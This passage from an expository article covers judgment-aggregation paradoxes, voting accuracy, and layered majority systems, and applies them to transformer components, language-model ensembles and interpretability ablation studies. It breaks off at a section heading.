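The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because it settles the conclusion by deduction instead of by a vote. It also needs an agreed list of premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another person's conclusion. Even when voters agree on the chain of reasoning, the result can depend on which step they vote on. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, consider the claim "(A or B) and (C or D)". Suppose one voter accepts only A and C, another accepts only B and D, and a third accepts nothing. If the group votes on A, B, C and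 D, it rejects all four and therefore the claim. If it votes one step later, on "A or B" and on "C or D", it accepts both by 2 to 1 and therefore the claim.

Distance-based rules also abandon voting on one proposition at a time. They select the consistent set of judgments that differs least, in total, from the members' opinions. In the contract case, adopting any one judge's opinions produces four disagreements with the other two judges, and answering "no" to everything produces five. This leaves a three-way tie between the judges, one of whom would find the defendant liable, so the rule guarantees consistency but doesn't settle this case.

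### Which procedure is more accurate

A consistent judgment can still be wrong. Bovens and Rabinowicz compared the two procedures under the assumptions of Condorcet's theorem, with voters who judge independently of one another and who each judge the two premises independently. Suppose that both premises are true and that each voter judges each premise correctly 70% of the time. A single voter accepts both premises, and hence the conclusion, with probability 0.7² = 49%, so a voter who is competent on each premise does slightly worse than a coin toss on the conclusion.

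With three voters, the majority is right about any one premise 78.4% of the time, so the premise-based procedure reaches the right conclusion 61.5% of the time (0.784²). Under the conclusion-based procedure, each voter is right about the conclusion 49% of the time, and the majority is right only 48.5% of the time. Adding voters widens the gap between the two procedures.

| Voters | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
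|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| 9 | 81.2% | 47.5% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 42.0% |

The conclusion-based procedure improves with group size only if each voter is right about both premises more than half of the time, which requires an accuracy above √0.5, or 70.7%, on each premise. Voters who are 75% accurate on each premise meet this standard, and a very large group of them would almost always be right under either procedure. The required accuracy rises with the number of premises, so if a conclusion depends on ten true premises, each voter needs to be more than 93.3% accurate on each one for adding voters to improve the result.

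When both premises are true, the difference between the two columns is also the probability that the procedures clash, because any majority for the conclusion is also a majority for each premise. This probability is 13% with three voters, 34% with nine and 58% with 101, and it approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If voters are 75% accurate, it falls towards zero instead. In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) proved that, under mild conditions, as the number of voters n grows, the worst-case probability of a clash is always zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or does not shrink.

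These figures assume that both premises are true. When both are false, voting on the conclusion becomes more accurate than voting on the premises. A voter then reaches the wrong conclusion only by wrongly accepting both premises, which happens 9% of the time. Three voters are right 97.7% of the time if they vote on the conclusion and 95.3% if they vote on the premises. If only one premise is true, the figures are 88.6% and 83.1%.

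The better procedure overall therefore depends on how often the premises are true. If each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, three voters reach the right conclusion 80.9% of the time with the conclusion-based procedure and 80.7% with the premise-based one. With nine voters, the premise-based procedure is right 90.6% of the time and the conclusion-based one 85.7%. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting on the conclusion generally does best in small groups, with less competent voters, and when the premises are usually false.

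That advantage comes largely from a bias towards "no". If each premise is true only 20% of the time, three voters are right 92.8% of the time when they vote on the conclusion and 90.1% when they vote on the premises. But both premises are true in only 4% of cases, so someone who always answered "no" would be right 96% of the time.

Many of these correct rejections also rest on mistakes, since a voter may wrongly accept one false premise and still reject the conclusion because of the other. If only answers reached without any mistake count, premise-based voting is always at least as good as conclusion-based voting, because whenever a majority of voters are right about both premises, the majority vote on each premise is also right. With three voters who are each 70% accurate on each premise, premise-based voting succeeds 61.5% of the time and conclusion-based voting 48.5%, whether the premises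 are true or false.

All of this assumes that the voters' errors are independent. If the three voters always made the same mistakes, the group would never contradict itself, and both procedures would be right 49% of the time when both premises are true. The dilemma arises only when voters disagree. A group's consistency is therefore weak evidence that its judgments are right, because a group whose members share every error is also consistent.

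### Unanimous conclusions with rejected reasons

Voters can unanimously accept a conclusion even though a majority rejects each reason for it. For example, the conclusion might be that at least one of three claims, a, b or c, is true.

| | a | b | c | a, b or c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Voter 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Voter 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Result | no (2–1) | no (2–1) | no (2–1) | yes (3–0) |

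Someone who saw only the final column would take this for the strongest possible support. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, studies the opposite case. Three judges must award damages if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused harm. Each judge rejects a different condition, so all three would deny damages. But a 2 to 1 majority supports each condition, so the premise-based procedure awards damages.

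In Nehring's example, the court can avoid the conflict by requiring more than two thirds of the votes for each point. If every point passes, fewer than a third of the judges reject each one, so at least one judge accepts all three. For "a, b or c", the equivalent remedy is to accept any claim that a third of the voters accept, even if the other two thirds reject it.

Changing the voting threshold does not solve the problem for more complicated decisions. Suppose that a decision requires at least two of four criteria, and that three voters all accept the first criterion while each also accepts a different one of the other three. Every voter therefore concludes "yes", but only the first criterion has a majority, so the premise-based procedure gives "no". Nehring proves a general result for decisions with four or more criteria that require a fixed number of them, more than one but fewer than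 all. Any rule that settles each criterion separately, other than a dictatorship, will overturn a unanimous conclusion for some pattern of opinions.

Nehring argues that a group should accept a unanimous conclusion in such cases when its members have a shared self-interest in the outcome, but that unanimity is a weak reason to accept it when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. If the group simply aims to be right, whether it should accept the conclusion depends on how easily its members could have agreed by mistake.

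For example, suppose that a, b and c are all false and that each voter judges each claim correctly 70% of the time, independently of everything else. A voter rejects all three claims only 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time and otherwise says "yes" to the conclusion, so all three voters wrongly say "yes" 0.657³ = 28% of the time. If they judged a single yes-or-no question with the same accuracy, they would all be wrong only 2.7% of the time. Majority voting on the conclusion gives the correct "no" 27% of the time, while voting on each claim separately gives it 48% of the time.

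This unanimity is also weak evidence. If exactly one of the claims is true, all three voters say "yes" 62% of the time, only 2.2 times as often as when all the claims are false. On a single yes-or-no question, a unanimous "yes" is 12.7 times as likely when the answer is "yes" as when it is "no". The agreement is weak evidence here even though the voters share no source of error, because each has three separate chances to reach the same wrong conclusion.

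### Components that output numbers

The problem can still arise when the components of a neural network contribute numbers instead of a judge's yes or no. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the example of three experts who estimate a country's future productivity, employment and gross domestic product (GDP), and who all agree that GDP equals productivity times employment.

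| | GDP per worker (€) | Workers | GDP (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

Each expert's estimates of productivity and employment multiply to that expert's estimate of GDP. But the median estimates of productivity and employment imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion. The average estimates imply €3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is €3,016 billion.

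Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem for such cases. It applies whenever three or more quantities are connected in a way that can't be seen from any two of them alone. No rule can then meet all six of these conditions: accept all consistent estimates, always return consistent ones, treat the experts equally, favour no estimate over another when the group splits between two, combine each quantity separately, and leave the result unchanged when one more expert adopts it. Averaging fails the last condition. If half of a group says 10 and the other half says 20, the average is 15, but it rises if someone who said 10 switches to 15.

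Averaging fails one of the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not rule it out for every kind of connection. If the experts had agreed that one quantity is the sum of two others, their averages would have respected this too, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A transformer combines its components' outputs by adding them, which also preserves relations of this kind. If every component's contribution respects such a relation, so does the total. Relations that involve multiplication or a threshold may not hold after averaging or adding, even if they hold for every component.

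As a remedy, Dietrich and List suggest a premise-based rule that multiplies the medians of productivity and employment. They also prove that contradictions between medians become vanishingly rare in very large groups if the experts err independently and are competent on every quantity. They call these assumptions very unrealistic, because experts share evidence and the evidence can mislead them all.

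Averaging works well in the special case of probabilities. Suppose the three judges express their verdicts as probabilities of 0 or 1. The average probability is two thirds that there was a valid contract, two thirds that the defendant broke it, and one third that both are true. These numbers are coherent, and the contradiction appears only when someone rounds each of them to "yes" or "no". A system can therefore avoid this form of the dilemma by passing probabilities along and rounding only its final answer, unless it must give separate yes-or-no answers to all three questions.

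### Logarithmic pooling and subagents that gain

Lee and colleagues use the fact that adding logits amounts to logarithmic pooling to ask when the parts of a network, which they call subagents, benefit from combining. A subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so it prefers the outcomes it considers likely. It gains from joining a group with the pooled distribution P if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution, P_i:

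Δ_i = E_P[log P_i] − E_{P_i}[log P_i] > 0

With only two possible outcomes, two subagents with different beliefs can never both gain. Suppose one gives "yes" a probability of 60% and the other 80%. Pooling them with equal weights gives 71%. The first subagent gains because the group gives its favourite outcome a higher probability than it did, and the second loses because the group gives that outcome a lower one. If the two favour opposite outcomes, both lose. Averaging the probabilities directly also cannot make every member gain, however many outcomes there are.

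When there are three or more outcomes, every member can gain from logarithmic pooling. For example, two subagents might both favour outcome A but differ about the alternatives.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Subagent 2 | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 90.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.540 to −0.509, because the group puts more weight on the outcome they both prefer. But this calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true, so the group's answer can be worse even when both subagents gain by their own standards. If B is the correct answer, pooling has reduced its probability from 19%, Subagent 1's estimate, to 4.9%, and has made the group more confident in the wrong answer than either subagent was.

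The same two subagents also produce a numerical version of the discursive dilemma. Suppose the system treats A, B and C as three separate yes-or-no questions and pools the subagents' probabilities for each. It gives A 80%, B 4.6% and C 4.6%, which add up to 89% even though exactly one of the three must be true. The incoherence comes from pooling one question at a time, since both subagents were coherent and so was the result of pooling all three outcomes together.

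Other results limit what can be inferred about a group's parts from its success. Lee and colleagues prove that for some collections of subagents, no choice of positive weights lets every subagent gain. A subagent can also gain from joining a group while one of its own smaller subagents loses. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents whose pooled distribution is exactly the original. A model's output therefore cannot show which subagents produced it, or whether any subagents correspond to real components of the model.

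No one appears to have demonstrated the discursive dilemma among the circuits of a trained model. To do so, researchers would have to find several components that each represent a position on the same connected propositions, and show that each component's positions are consistent. They would then have to show that combining these positions causes the model's inconsistent answers, for instance by changing one component and seeing the contradiction disappear. Many components would not meet the first condition. For example, an attention head that raises the scores of all country names does not represent a position on whether a contract was valid. The theorems show that combining consistent parts can produce an inconsistent whole, but a model may contradict itself for many other reasons.

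### Language models trained on many authors

The closest experiment concerns the people who write a model's training text rather than the model's components. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) set out to explain why language models contradicted themselves. One model of that period, XLM-RoBERTa, placed Warsaw north of Berlin and Berlin north of Paris, but Paris north of Warsaw.

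Betz and Richardson suspected that a model's confidence in a statement reflects the share of authors who assert it. These shares can be inconsistent with one another even if each author is consistent. Suppose three authors rank three tennis players by height, from tallest to shortest, as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two of the three say that X is taller than Y, two that Y is taller than Z, and two that Z is taller than X.

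To test this idea, the researchers simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author ranked some or all of 200 items in a consistent order and wrote short arguments about that order in an artificial language. Each society produced 101,000 texts, on which the researchers trained a new copy of T5, a transformer developed by Google. They measured the model's confidence in a statement by hiding the word for the relation (such as "taller" or "shorter") and reading the probability the model gave each option.

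The models' confidence typically differed from the authors' vote share by 10 to 15 percentage points on statements where more than two thirds of the authors had expressed a view. When no author had expressed a view, the models' confidence was typically 34 to 44 points from 50%, so they often strongly favored one answer.

Betz and Richardson then took sets of three statements that could not all be true and counted a violation whenever the model's two lowest confidences added up to more than 1. Some models had violations in as many as one in five cases. The frequency of violations correlated with the frequency in the authors' own vote shares (r = 0.54), and Betz and Richardson concluded that the models had run into discursive dilemmas.

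This conclusion is plausible but stronger than the evidence. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation between models. The test is also stricter than the laws of probability. Three statements that cannot all be true can coherently each have a probability of two thirds, as in the tennis example. Some of the violations may therefore be reasonable uncertainty that would become contradictory only if someone rounded the probabilities to "true" or "false".

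The experiment also tested a remedy. Each model wrote texts that began from statements it strongly believed, then trained on sentences from those texts. In one group of societies with 15 authors who disagreed widely, this reduced the rate of violations from about 15% to less than 4%. A successor study, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023), again found that newly trained T5 models were inconsistent overall and that training on their own texts gradually made their beliefs coherent. Coherent beliefs can still be inaccurate, though, and the experiment defined no correct answer for the rankings the simulated authors disagreed about. Betz and Richardson left open whether large models trained on ordinary text contradict themselves for the same reason.

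### Merging reasoning steps instead of answers

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a system can compare their reasons as well as their conclusions. Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this in *Reasoning Consensus*. They had four open models from different developers each answer every question three times. Another model split the twelve written arguments into steps, linked each step to its premises, and helped merge steps that meant the same thing.

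The system then gives each merged step a weight. A basic fact's weight is the share of the twelve arguments that state it. A later step's weight is the share of arguments that state it multiplied by the average weight of its premises. If a step has several sets of premises, the system uses the best-supported set. For example, a step that appears in 8 of the 12 arguments and rests on premises with an average weight of 0.5 has a weight of about 0.33. The system chooses the answer with the highest weight. Unlike purely premise-based voting, this method counts how many arguments reach an answer, but the answer also needs widely shared reasons.

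On seven sets of questions about law, science, medicine, stories and formal logic, the method was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote on the same twelve answers. Over three runs, it corrected 110 of the majority's errors and introduced 91 new ones. It helped most clearly on the 5.3% of questions where the vote was tied, getting 49.4% of them right, compared with 40.9% for a random choice among the tied answers. It also did better on questions that required expert knowledge, correcting 58 errors and introducing 33, because correct arguments in these subjects tended to cite the same facts and rules.

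The method did slightly worse than voting on formal logic, at 84.4% against 85.4%. The loss came from questions whose correct answer was "uncertain", where it introduced nine errors and corrected one. There are many ways to argue that a statement can be neither proved nor disproved, so correct arguments shared few steps and the method gave them little weight. The case of "a, b or c" is similar, but those three voters rejected one another's reasons, and leaving a reason out of an argument does not mean rejecting it. Several different routes to an answer may all be sound, and if so, their variety should increase confidence rather than lower it.

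Comparing reasons also took 4.1 times as many tokens as majority voting, and it was less accurate than voting when a weaker model extracted the steps. However, it lets readers see where the arguments diverge. In one tax-law question, eight of the twelve arguments gave the wrong answer because they assumed that the wrong person was the taxpayer. The merged graph shows the step where those eight diverged from the other four, while a vote count would show only the 8 to 4 split.

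Models can share mistaken steps just as they can share wrong answers. Parulekar and colleagues warn that a step gets a high weight because several arguments stated it, whether or not it is correct, so a mistake common to several models gains weight just as a truth does. Still, in 80% of the cases where both their method and majority voting failed, at least one of the twelve arguments had reached the right answer. All twelve were therefore wrong on only about 6% of the questions, and a perfect method of choosing among them could have been right on about 94%.

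## How errors pass through layers of voting

Many systems combine their components' outputs in stages. Each group of components votes on an answer, and a further vote decides between the groups' answers. Political scientists call this indirect majority voting, and an electoral college is one example. Each group passes on only its winning answer, so losing votes have no effect on later stages.

### Three groups of three

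A single majority vote among nine independent voters who are each right 70% of the time is right 90.1% of the time. Suppose the nine instead form three groups of three. Each group's majority is right 78.4% of the time, and a majority of the three groups is right with probability

0.784³ + 3 × 0.784² × 0.216 = 88.0%

The difference comes from votes that split 5 to 4. In the grouped system, four votes win if two of them fall in one group and two in another. That happens in 27 of the 126 ways to place four votes among nine voters, so grouping reverses 21% of 5 to 4 results. The majority of five is wrong on 7.4% of questions and right on 17.2%, so grouping corrects a wrong majority on 1.6% of questions and overturns a right one on 3.7%, a net loss of 2.1 percentage points.

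Böttcher and Kernell (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*, prove that if independent voters are equally accurate and right more than half the time, a single vote is more reliable than a layered one, however many layers it has. With 27 voters who are each 70% accurate, a single vote is right 98.6% of the time, while three layers of three-way votes are right 96.0% of the time. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015), an overview of voting among classifiers, likewise favours methods with as few stages as possible.

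The minority that can win shrinks as a system grows. If 81 voters hold a single vote, 41 are needed to win. If they split into three groups of 27, 28 are enough, with 14 in each of two groups. Nine groups of nine lower the number to 25, and four layers of three-way votes lower it to 16. Böttcher and Kernell prove that in a two-stage system the winning minority is smallest when the number of groups equals the number of voters in each, and that in large systems this arrangement is also the least accurate. The exact division often matters little, though. When fifteen voters are each right 70% of the time, a single majority vote is right 95.0% of the time, and a two-stage vote is right 92.9% of the time with either three groups of five or five groups of three.

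When voters are right less than half of the time, the result reverses and the layered vote is better, because the majorities it overturns are usually wrong. A grouped system can therefore be more robust to damage even though it is less reliable. Boland (2001), in *Signatures of indirect majority systems*, considers machines that run as long as a majority of their parts work, with parts that fail at random at a constant rate. The grouped machine lasts longer on average, because it can keep running after most parts have failed if the working ones are in the right places. With nine parts, four can be enough, and the grouped machine lasts 0.756 times the average life of one part, compared with 0.746 for the ungrouped machine.

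### An opinion leader in a layered system

Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, extended the comparison to voters or machine parts that depend on one another. One of their models is the opinion leader described earlier, whom each voter sometimes copies. If voters copy often enough, each is more likely to be wrong than right when the leader is wrong. Böttcher and Kernell's reversed result then applies, so layers improve accuracy on the questions the leader gets wrong and still reduce it on the rest.

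The table shows the overall effect for nine voters when they and the leader are all 70% accurate.

| Chance of copying the leader | Single vote | Three groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| 0.2 | 86.4% | 85.0% |
| 0.5 | 74.8% | 75.1% |

Strong dependence thus removes the disadvantage of layers, but mainly by making both systems worse.

### Three sources copied to nine components

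In the opinion-leader model, every group has the same leader. When components rely on several sources, the result also depends on which components share a group.

Suppose three independent sources, A, B and C, each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. Nine components copy these sources exactly, three per source. The components form three groups of three. Each group takes a majority vote, and a final vote among the groups decides the answer.

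In one arrangement, every group contains one copy each of A, B and C. The groups therefore all reach the same verdict, and the final vote is always 3 to 0. It is wrong whenever at least two sources are wrong, which happens 21.6% of the time. In the other arrangement, each group contains all three copies of one source, so each group is unanimous and the final vote is a vote among A, B and C.

| How the groups are formed | Final vote | How often it occurs | How often it is right |
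|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of each source per group | 3–0 | 100% | 78.4% |
| All copies of one source per group | 3–0 | 37% | 92.7% |
| All copies of one source per group | 2–1 | 63% | 70.0% |

Both arrangements give the same final answer to every question, so both are 78.4% accurate. They also have the same effective number of votes, n_eff. In each, nine of the 36 pairs of components share a source, so the average error correlation is 0.25 and n_eff is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 3. Accuracy and n_eff therefore can't distinguish the two arrangements, even though a unanimous final vote is strong evidence in one and adds nothing in the other.

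Suppose the system's operator asks a person to check every answer on which the final vote is split. With groups formed by source, the person would see 63% of the questions, including seven eighths of those the system gets wrong. The person would miss the remaining errors, on 2.7% of questions, where all three sources are wrong. With mixed groups, the person would never see a question. The sources disagree just as often, but each of the three groups outvotes the dissenting source 2 to 1, so the final vote is always unanimous.

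The warning can still reach the final vote when groups mix copies of different sources. If one group holds two copies of A and one of B, the second holds two of B and one of C, and the third holds two of C and one of A, each source has a majority in one group, so the three verdicts again match the three sources. A source's dissent reaches the final vote only if that source, alone or with others that agree with it, has a majority in some group.

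### What a bare verdict leaves out

A group's verdict alone doesn't show how close its vote was. Suppose nine independent voters form three groups. Two groups vote "yes" by 2 to 1, and the third votes "no" unanimously. The final answer is "yes", although five of the nine voters said "no". If the groups reported their vote counts, the final stage could add them up and recover the 90.1% accuracy of a single vote among all nine.

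Vote counts are less useful when components copy one another. The following table shows the information the final stage could get from the mixed groups when two sources agree and the third disagrees. The third column gives the confidence of someone who assumes the groups, voters or sources in the report are independent.

| What each mixed group reports | What the final stage sees | Confidence assuming independence | How often such a result is right |
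|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 3 groups to 0 | 98.0% | 78.4% |
| Vote count | 6 components to 3 | 92.7% | 70.0% |
| Vote of each source | 2 sources to 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Vote counts show that there was dissent, but not that the three dissenters represent one source and the six others only two. If the sources are named, the final stage can count each one once. In this example, reporting whether the group was unanimous would be enough to separate unanimous answers, which are right 92.7% of the time, from split ones, which are right 70% of the time. A system of unknown structure would need to report the sources themselves.

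Karge studies a different signal, voters' confidence in their own reliability. Voters learn from feedback on earlier questions how often they are right, and abstain unless they are confident enough that their accuracy exceeds one half. This filters out inaccurate voters. However, Karge assumes that the voters' private judgments are independent, and a component's record of success cannot show whether it is copying the same source as its neighbours.

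Reporting only a verdict also leaves out the reasons for it. If the three judges in the contract case report only that the defendant is not liable, a higher court cannot know that a majority found a valid contract and a majority found a breach, so it cannot use the premise-based procedure.

Components inside a transformer add numbers to the residual stream, so later layers can receive the margin of a vote as well as its result. A system in which models exchange only their final answers loses the margin at every stage.

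### Restoring a signal between unreliable steps

Discarding the minority can also be useful. In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann asked how a machine could compute reliably if every part sometimes fails. These parts are gates, small devices that turn a few inputs of 0 or 1 into one output. A noisy gate gives the wrong output with some probability ε.

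Errors accumulate when many such gates work in sequence. If a bit passes through 100 gates that should leave it unchanged, and each flips it 1% of the time, the final value is right only 57% of the time. Von Neumann solved this by running several copies of each computation and alternating stages of computation with stages of correction. In a correction stage, each majority gate takes three copies of a signal and outputs the most common value.

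If each of the three inputs is wrong with probability a, independently of the others, the output of a noisy majority gate is wrong with probability

m(a) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3a² − 2a³)

The term 3a² − 2a³ is the chance that at least two inputs are wrong, and the rest of the formula accounts for the gate's own failures. With ε at 1%, an error rate of 20% falls to 11.2% after one layer of majority gates, then to 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.1% after the next three. It settles at about 1.03% and cannot fall below 1%, because the last gate can always fail. The inputs to each gate must err independently, so these four layers need 3⁴ = 81 separate copies of the preceding computation.

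Voting corrects errors only if the gates are reliable enough. Suppose each input is wrong with probability ½ − d, where d is small. Taking the majority multiplies d by about 3/2, and the gate's own noise multiplies the result by 1 − 2ε. The signal therefore grows only if (1 − 2ε) × 3/2 is greater than 1, which means that ε must be below 1/6. At higher noise levels, adding layers only brings the output closer to a coin toss.

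Von Neumann proved that reliable computation is possible if ε, the probability that a gate fails, is below 0.0073. "Reliable" means that the chance of a wrong output stays below some fixed level under one half, however long the computation. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that the exact limit for three-input gates is 1/6, and that no other three-input gate can do better than a majority gate. The result covers formulas, in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate, and it requires every gate to fail with the same known probability. If gates may also fail less often than ε, the limit has been proven only to lie between 0.084 and 1/6.

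Layers of voting help in a long computation because the devices that count the votes also fail, and each step uses the results of the last. Without correction between steps, small errors would build up until the output was useless. Layers of human voters usually make the result worse. In a single vote among nine people, we assume that someone can count the votes perfectly and that the result is final, so extra layers have no such errors to correct.

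### Faults that correction cannot repair

Hajek and Weller assume that gates fail independently of one another and of the input, and that the machine can read the original input in many places without error. If the input is wrong, every copy of it contains the same error. Setting a to 1 in the formula gives an output error of 1 − ε. The majority gate outputs whichever value most of its inputs carry, so it almost always outputs the wrong one.

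Suppose a machine only has to carry one bit, the input is wrong 10% of the time, and each gate fails 1% of the time. Even with unlimited layers of correction, the final output is wrong about 10.8% of the time. The copies of the bit will nearly always agree, because correction removes the random differences between them but leaves the input error they share.

The same limit applies to faults that affect several copies at once. If three copies each fail independently 1% of the time, at least two fail together about 0.03% of the time. A common cause that disables all three 0.1% of the time would produce more than three times as many wrong majorities. Making the individual copies more reliable would not reduce the total below 0.1%.

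The mixed groups in the three-source example act as a correction stage. Each group receives one copy from every source, removes any lone dissent, and outputs the same value as the other groups. Removing lone dissent is the right way to handle a random fault. When the sources split 2 to 1, the dissenter is wrong 70% of the time and right 30% of the time, and a majority gate cannot distinguish the two cases.

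*Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) connects von Neumann's design to populations of small language models and describes replicas of one frozen model as a maximally correlated ensemble. Random sampling can still make the replicas' outputs differ, and a vote can remove some of the errors it causes, but not an error that the model makes on every run.

### When grouping improves accuracy

Grouping can help when one source has many more copies than the others. Suppose seven of nine components copy source A, one copies B and one copies C. A single vote among all nine always matches A and is right 70% of the time. If the seven copies of A form one group and the copies of B and C each form their own, A has only one vote in three, and accuracy rises to 78.4%.

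Böttcher and Kernell describe a similar benefit when the most competent voters often abstain. In one of their examples, three people vote in each of two groups whose members are right 90% of the time, and five vote in a third group whose members are right 10% of the time. A single vote among all eleven is right 68% of the time. If each group instead gets one vote, decided by its majority, the result is right 95% of the time, because the third group's higher turnout no longer gives it extra weight.

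Animals that live in groups may benefit in a less deliberate way. In *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, Kao and Couzin (2019) modelled flocks and schools whose members form subgroups. Each animal follows one of two cues. Members perceive the first cue independently, but they all perceive the second identically, so it is either right or wrong for the whole group.

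The main example has 51 animals, each of which follows a separate cue with probability 0.6 and a shared cue otherwise. The separate cue is right 65% of the time and the shared cue 50%. When the shared cue is wrong, an animal is right with probability only 0.6 × 0.65 = 39%, so most of a large group will usually be wrong. Groups of five do best, at about 62%, while a single vote of all 51 is right about 53% of the time.

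Kao and Couzin found that the best way to divide the 51 animals was into six single animals and one subgroup of 45, each with one vote. This raises accuracy to about 58%, the same as a single vote among about 18 animals. The large subgroup usually follows the shared cue, but the six others can outvote it. If votes were weighted by subgroup size, the 45 would always win and the benefit would disappear. In this case, grouping mainly limits the harm done by the shared cue, and the 51 animals are still slightly less accurate than one animal deciding alone (59%).

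If the subgroups must be about equal in size, the best number is close to the square root of the number of animals, which for 49 animals means about seven subgroups of seven. This arrangement discards the most information, which can help when a shared cue dominates but makes it close to the worst arrangement when members err independently. These results hold only if the animals are right more than half of the time overall; otherwise the predictions reverse. The benefit also requires a shared cue strong enough to mislead most of the group. Kao and Couzin do not model cues that only some subgroups share, and they note that the effect of spreading correlated information or expertise across subgroups is not yet understood.

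The final voting rule can greatly affect how often a human institution is right. *Epistemic aspects of representative government* (Goodin and Spiekermann, 2012) considers a parliament of about 600 members, each right 55% of the time. A free vote would be right 99.3% of the time. If three equal parties each decide by internal majority and then vote as a bloc, and any two can win, the parliament is right 98.3% of the time. With two parties of 275 members and one of 51, accuracy under the same rule is still 97.6%. But if no majority can form without the small party, accuracy falls to 76.2%, because the decision can be no more reliable than the judgment of those 51 members.

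Small groups may compensate by deliberating. Goodin and Spiekermann argue that discussion can uncover new evidence, improve the options and test the premises behind a conclusion, none of which a vote count can do. Discussion can also make the members' errors more alike, and Goodin and Spiekermann do not model which effect is larger.

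## Experiments that remove or alter parts of one network

To find out what an attention head or a neuron does, researchers usually change its output while the network is running and see how the network's final output changes. They call this ablation. The common versions replace the component's output with zeros, its average over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt.

Researchers then compare a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the component's own term in the sum that makes up the logits. The total effect is the change in the output when the component is removed and all the later components have reacted. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the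 other 0.3. Researchers call this self-repair.

Ablation measures how robust a behaviour is to losing parts of the network. It cannot show whether the remaining parts reach the answer independently, because a behaviour can also survive when the parts are exact copies of one another and make the same errors.

### Networks that survive missing parts

Some of the first evidence came from image classifiers called residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer. The signal can pass through each block or skip it, so a network with n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a network with 54 blocks to sort small photographs into ten classes, then deleted blocks. Removing almost any single block made no noticeable difference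 to performance. In VGG, an older design without skip connections, removing any one layer reduced performance to chance. The residual network misclassified only about 20% of the images with ten blocks removed, and its error also rose gradually when they shuffled the order of the blocks.

Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths behave like an ensemble and do not strongly depend on each other, even though they are trained jointly. This means that one path still works when another is missing, but the paths could still make the same errors. All 2⁵⁴ paths are built from the same 54 blocks, and each block is on half of the paths. The tests measured how fast performance fell as damage increased, not whether the paths misclassify the same images.

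In language models, the best-studied case is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, does this. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers knocked out the name movers, several other heads that do not normally copy the name, which they called "backup name movers", began to do so. They also found heads that make the correct name less likely in the intact model, and speculated that these "hedge" to limit the penalty for confident mistakes.

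Backup heads do not ensure that the model answers correctly. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small gets only about 80% of these prompts right with all its heads in place.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each layer in turn. When they ablated an attention layer, a later one often contributed more. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top-scoring token, lowered it less when an attention layer that supported that token was ablated. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

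The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and the ablated network. Almost all of the response at that layer came from the feed-forward layers suppressing the answer less, so much of the apparent repair was a reduction in existing suppression.

An earlier explanation for backups was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so something else must be able to produce backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may sometimes break components, which would favor networks that still work when parts fail.

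The experiments measured repair by the score of the model's top-ranked token, and they used prompts that the model could complete correctly. Repair therefore preserved correct answers. If the top-ranked token had been wrong, the same repair would presumably have restored the mistake.

### Partial and noisy repair

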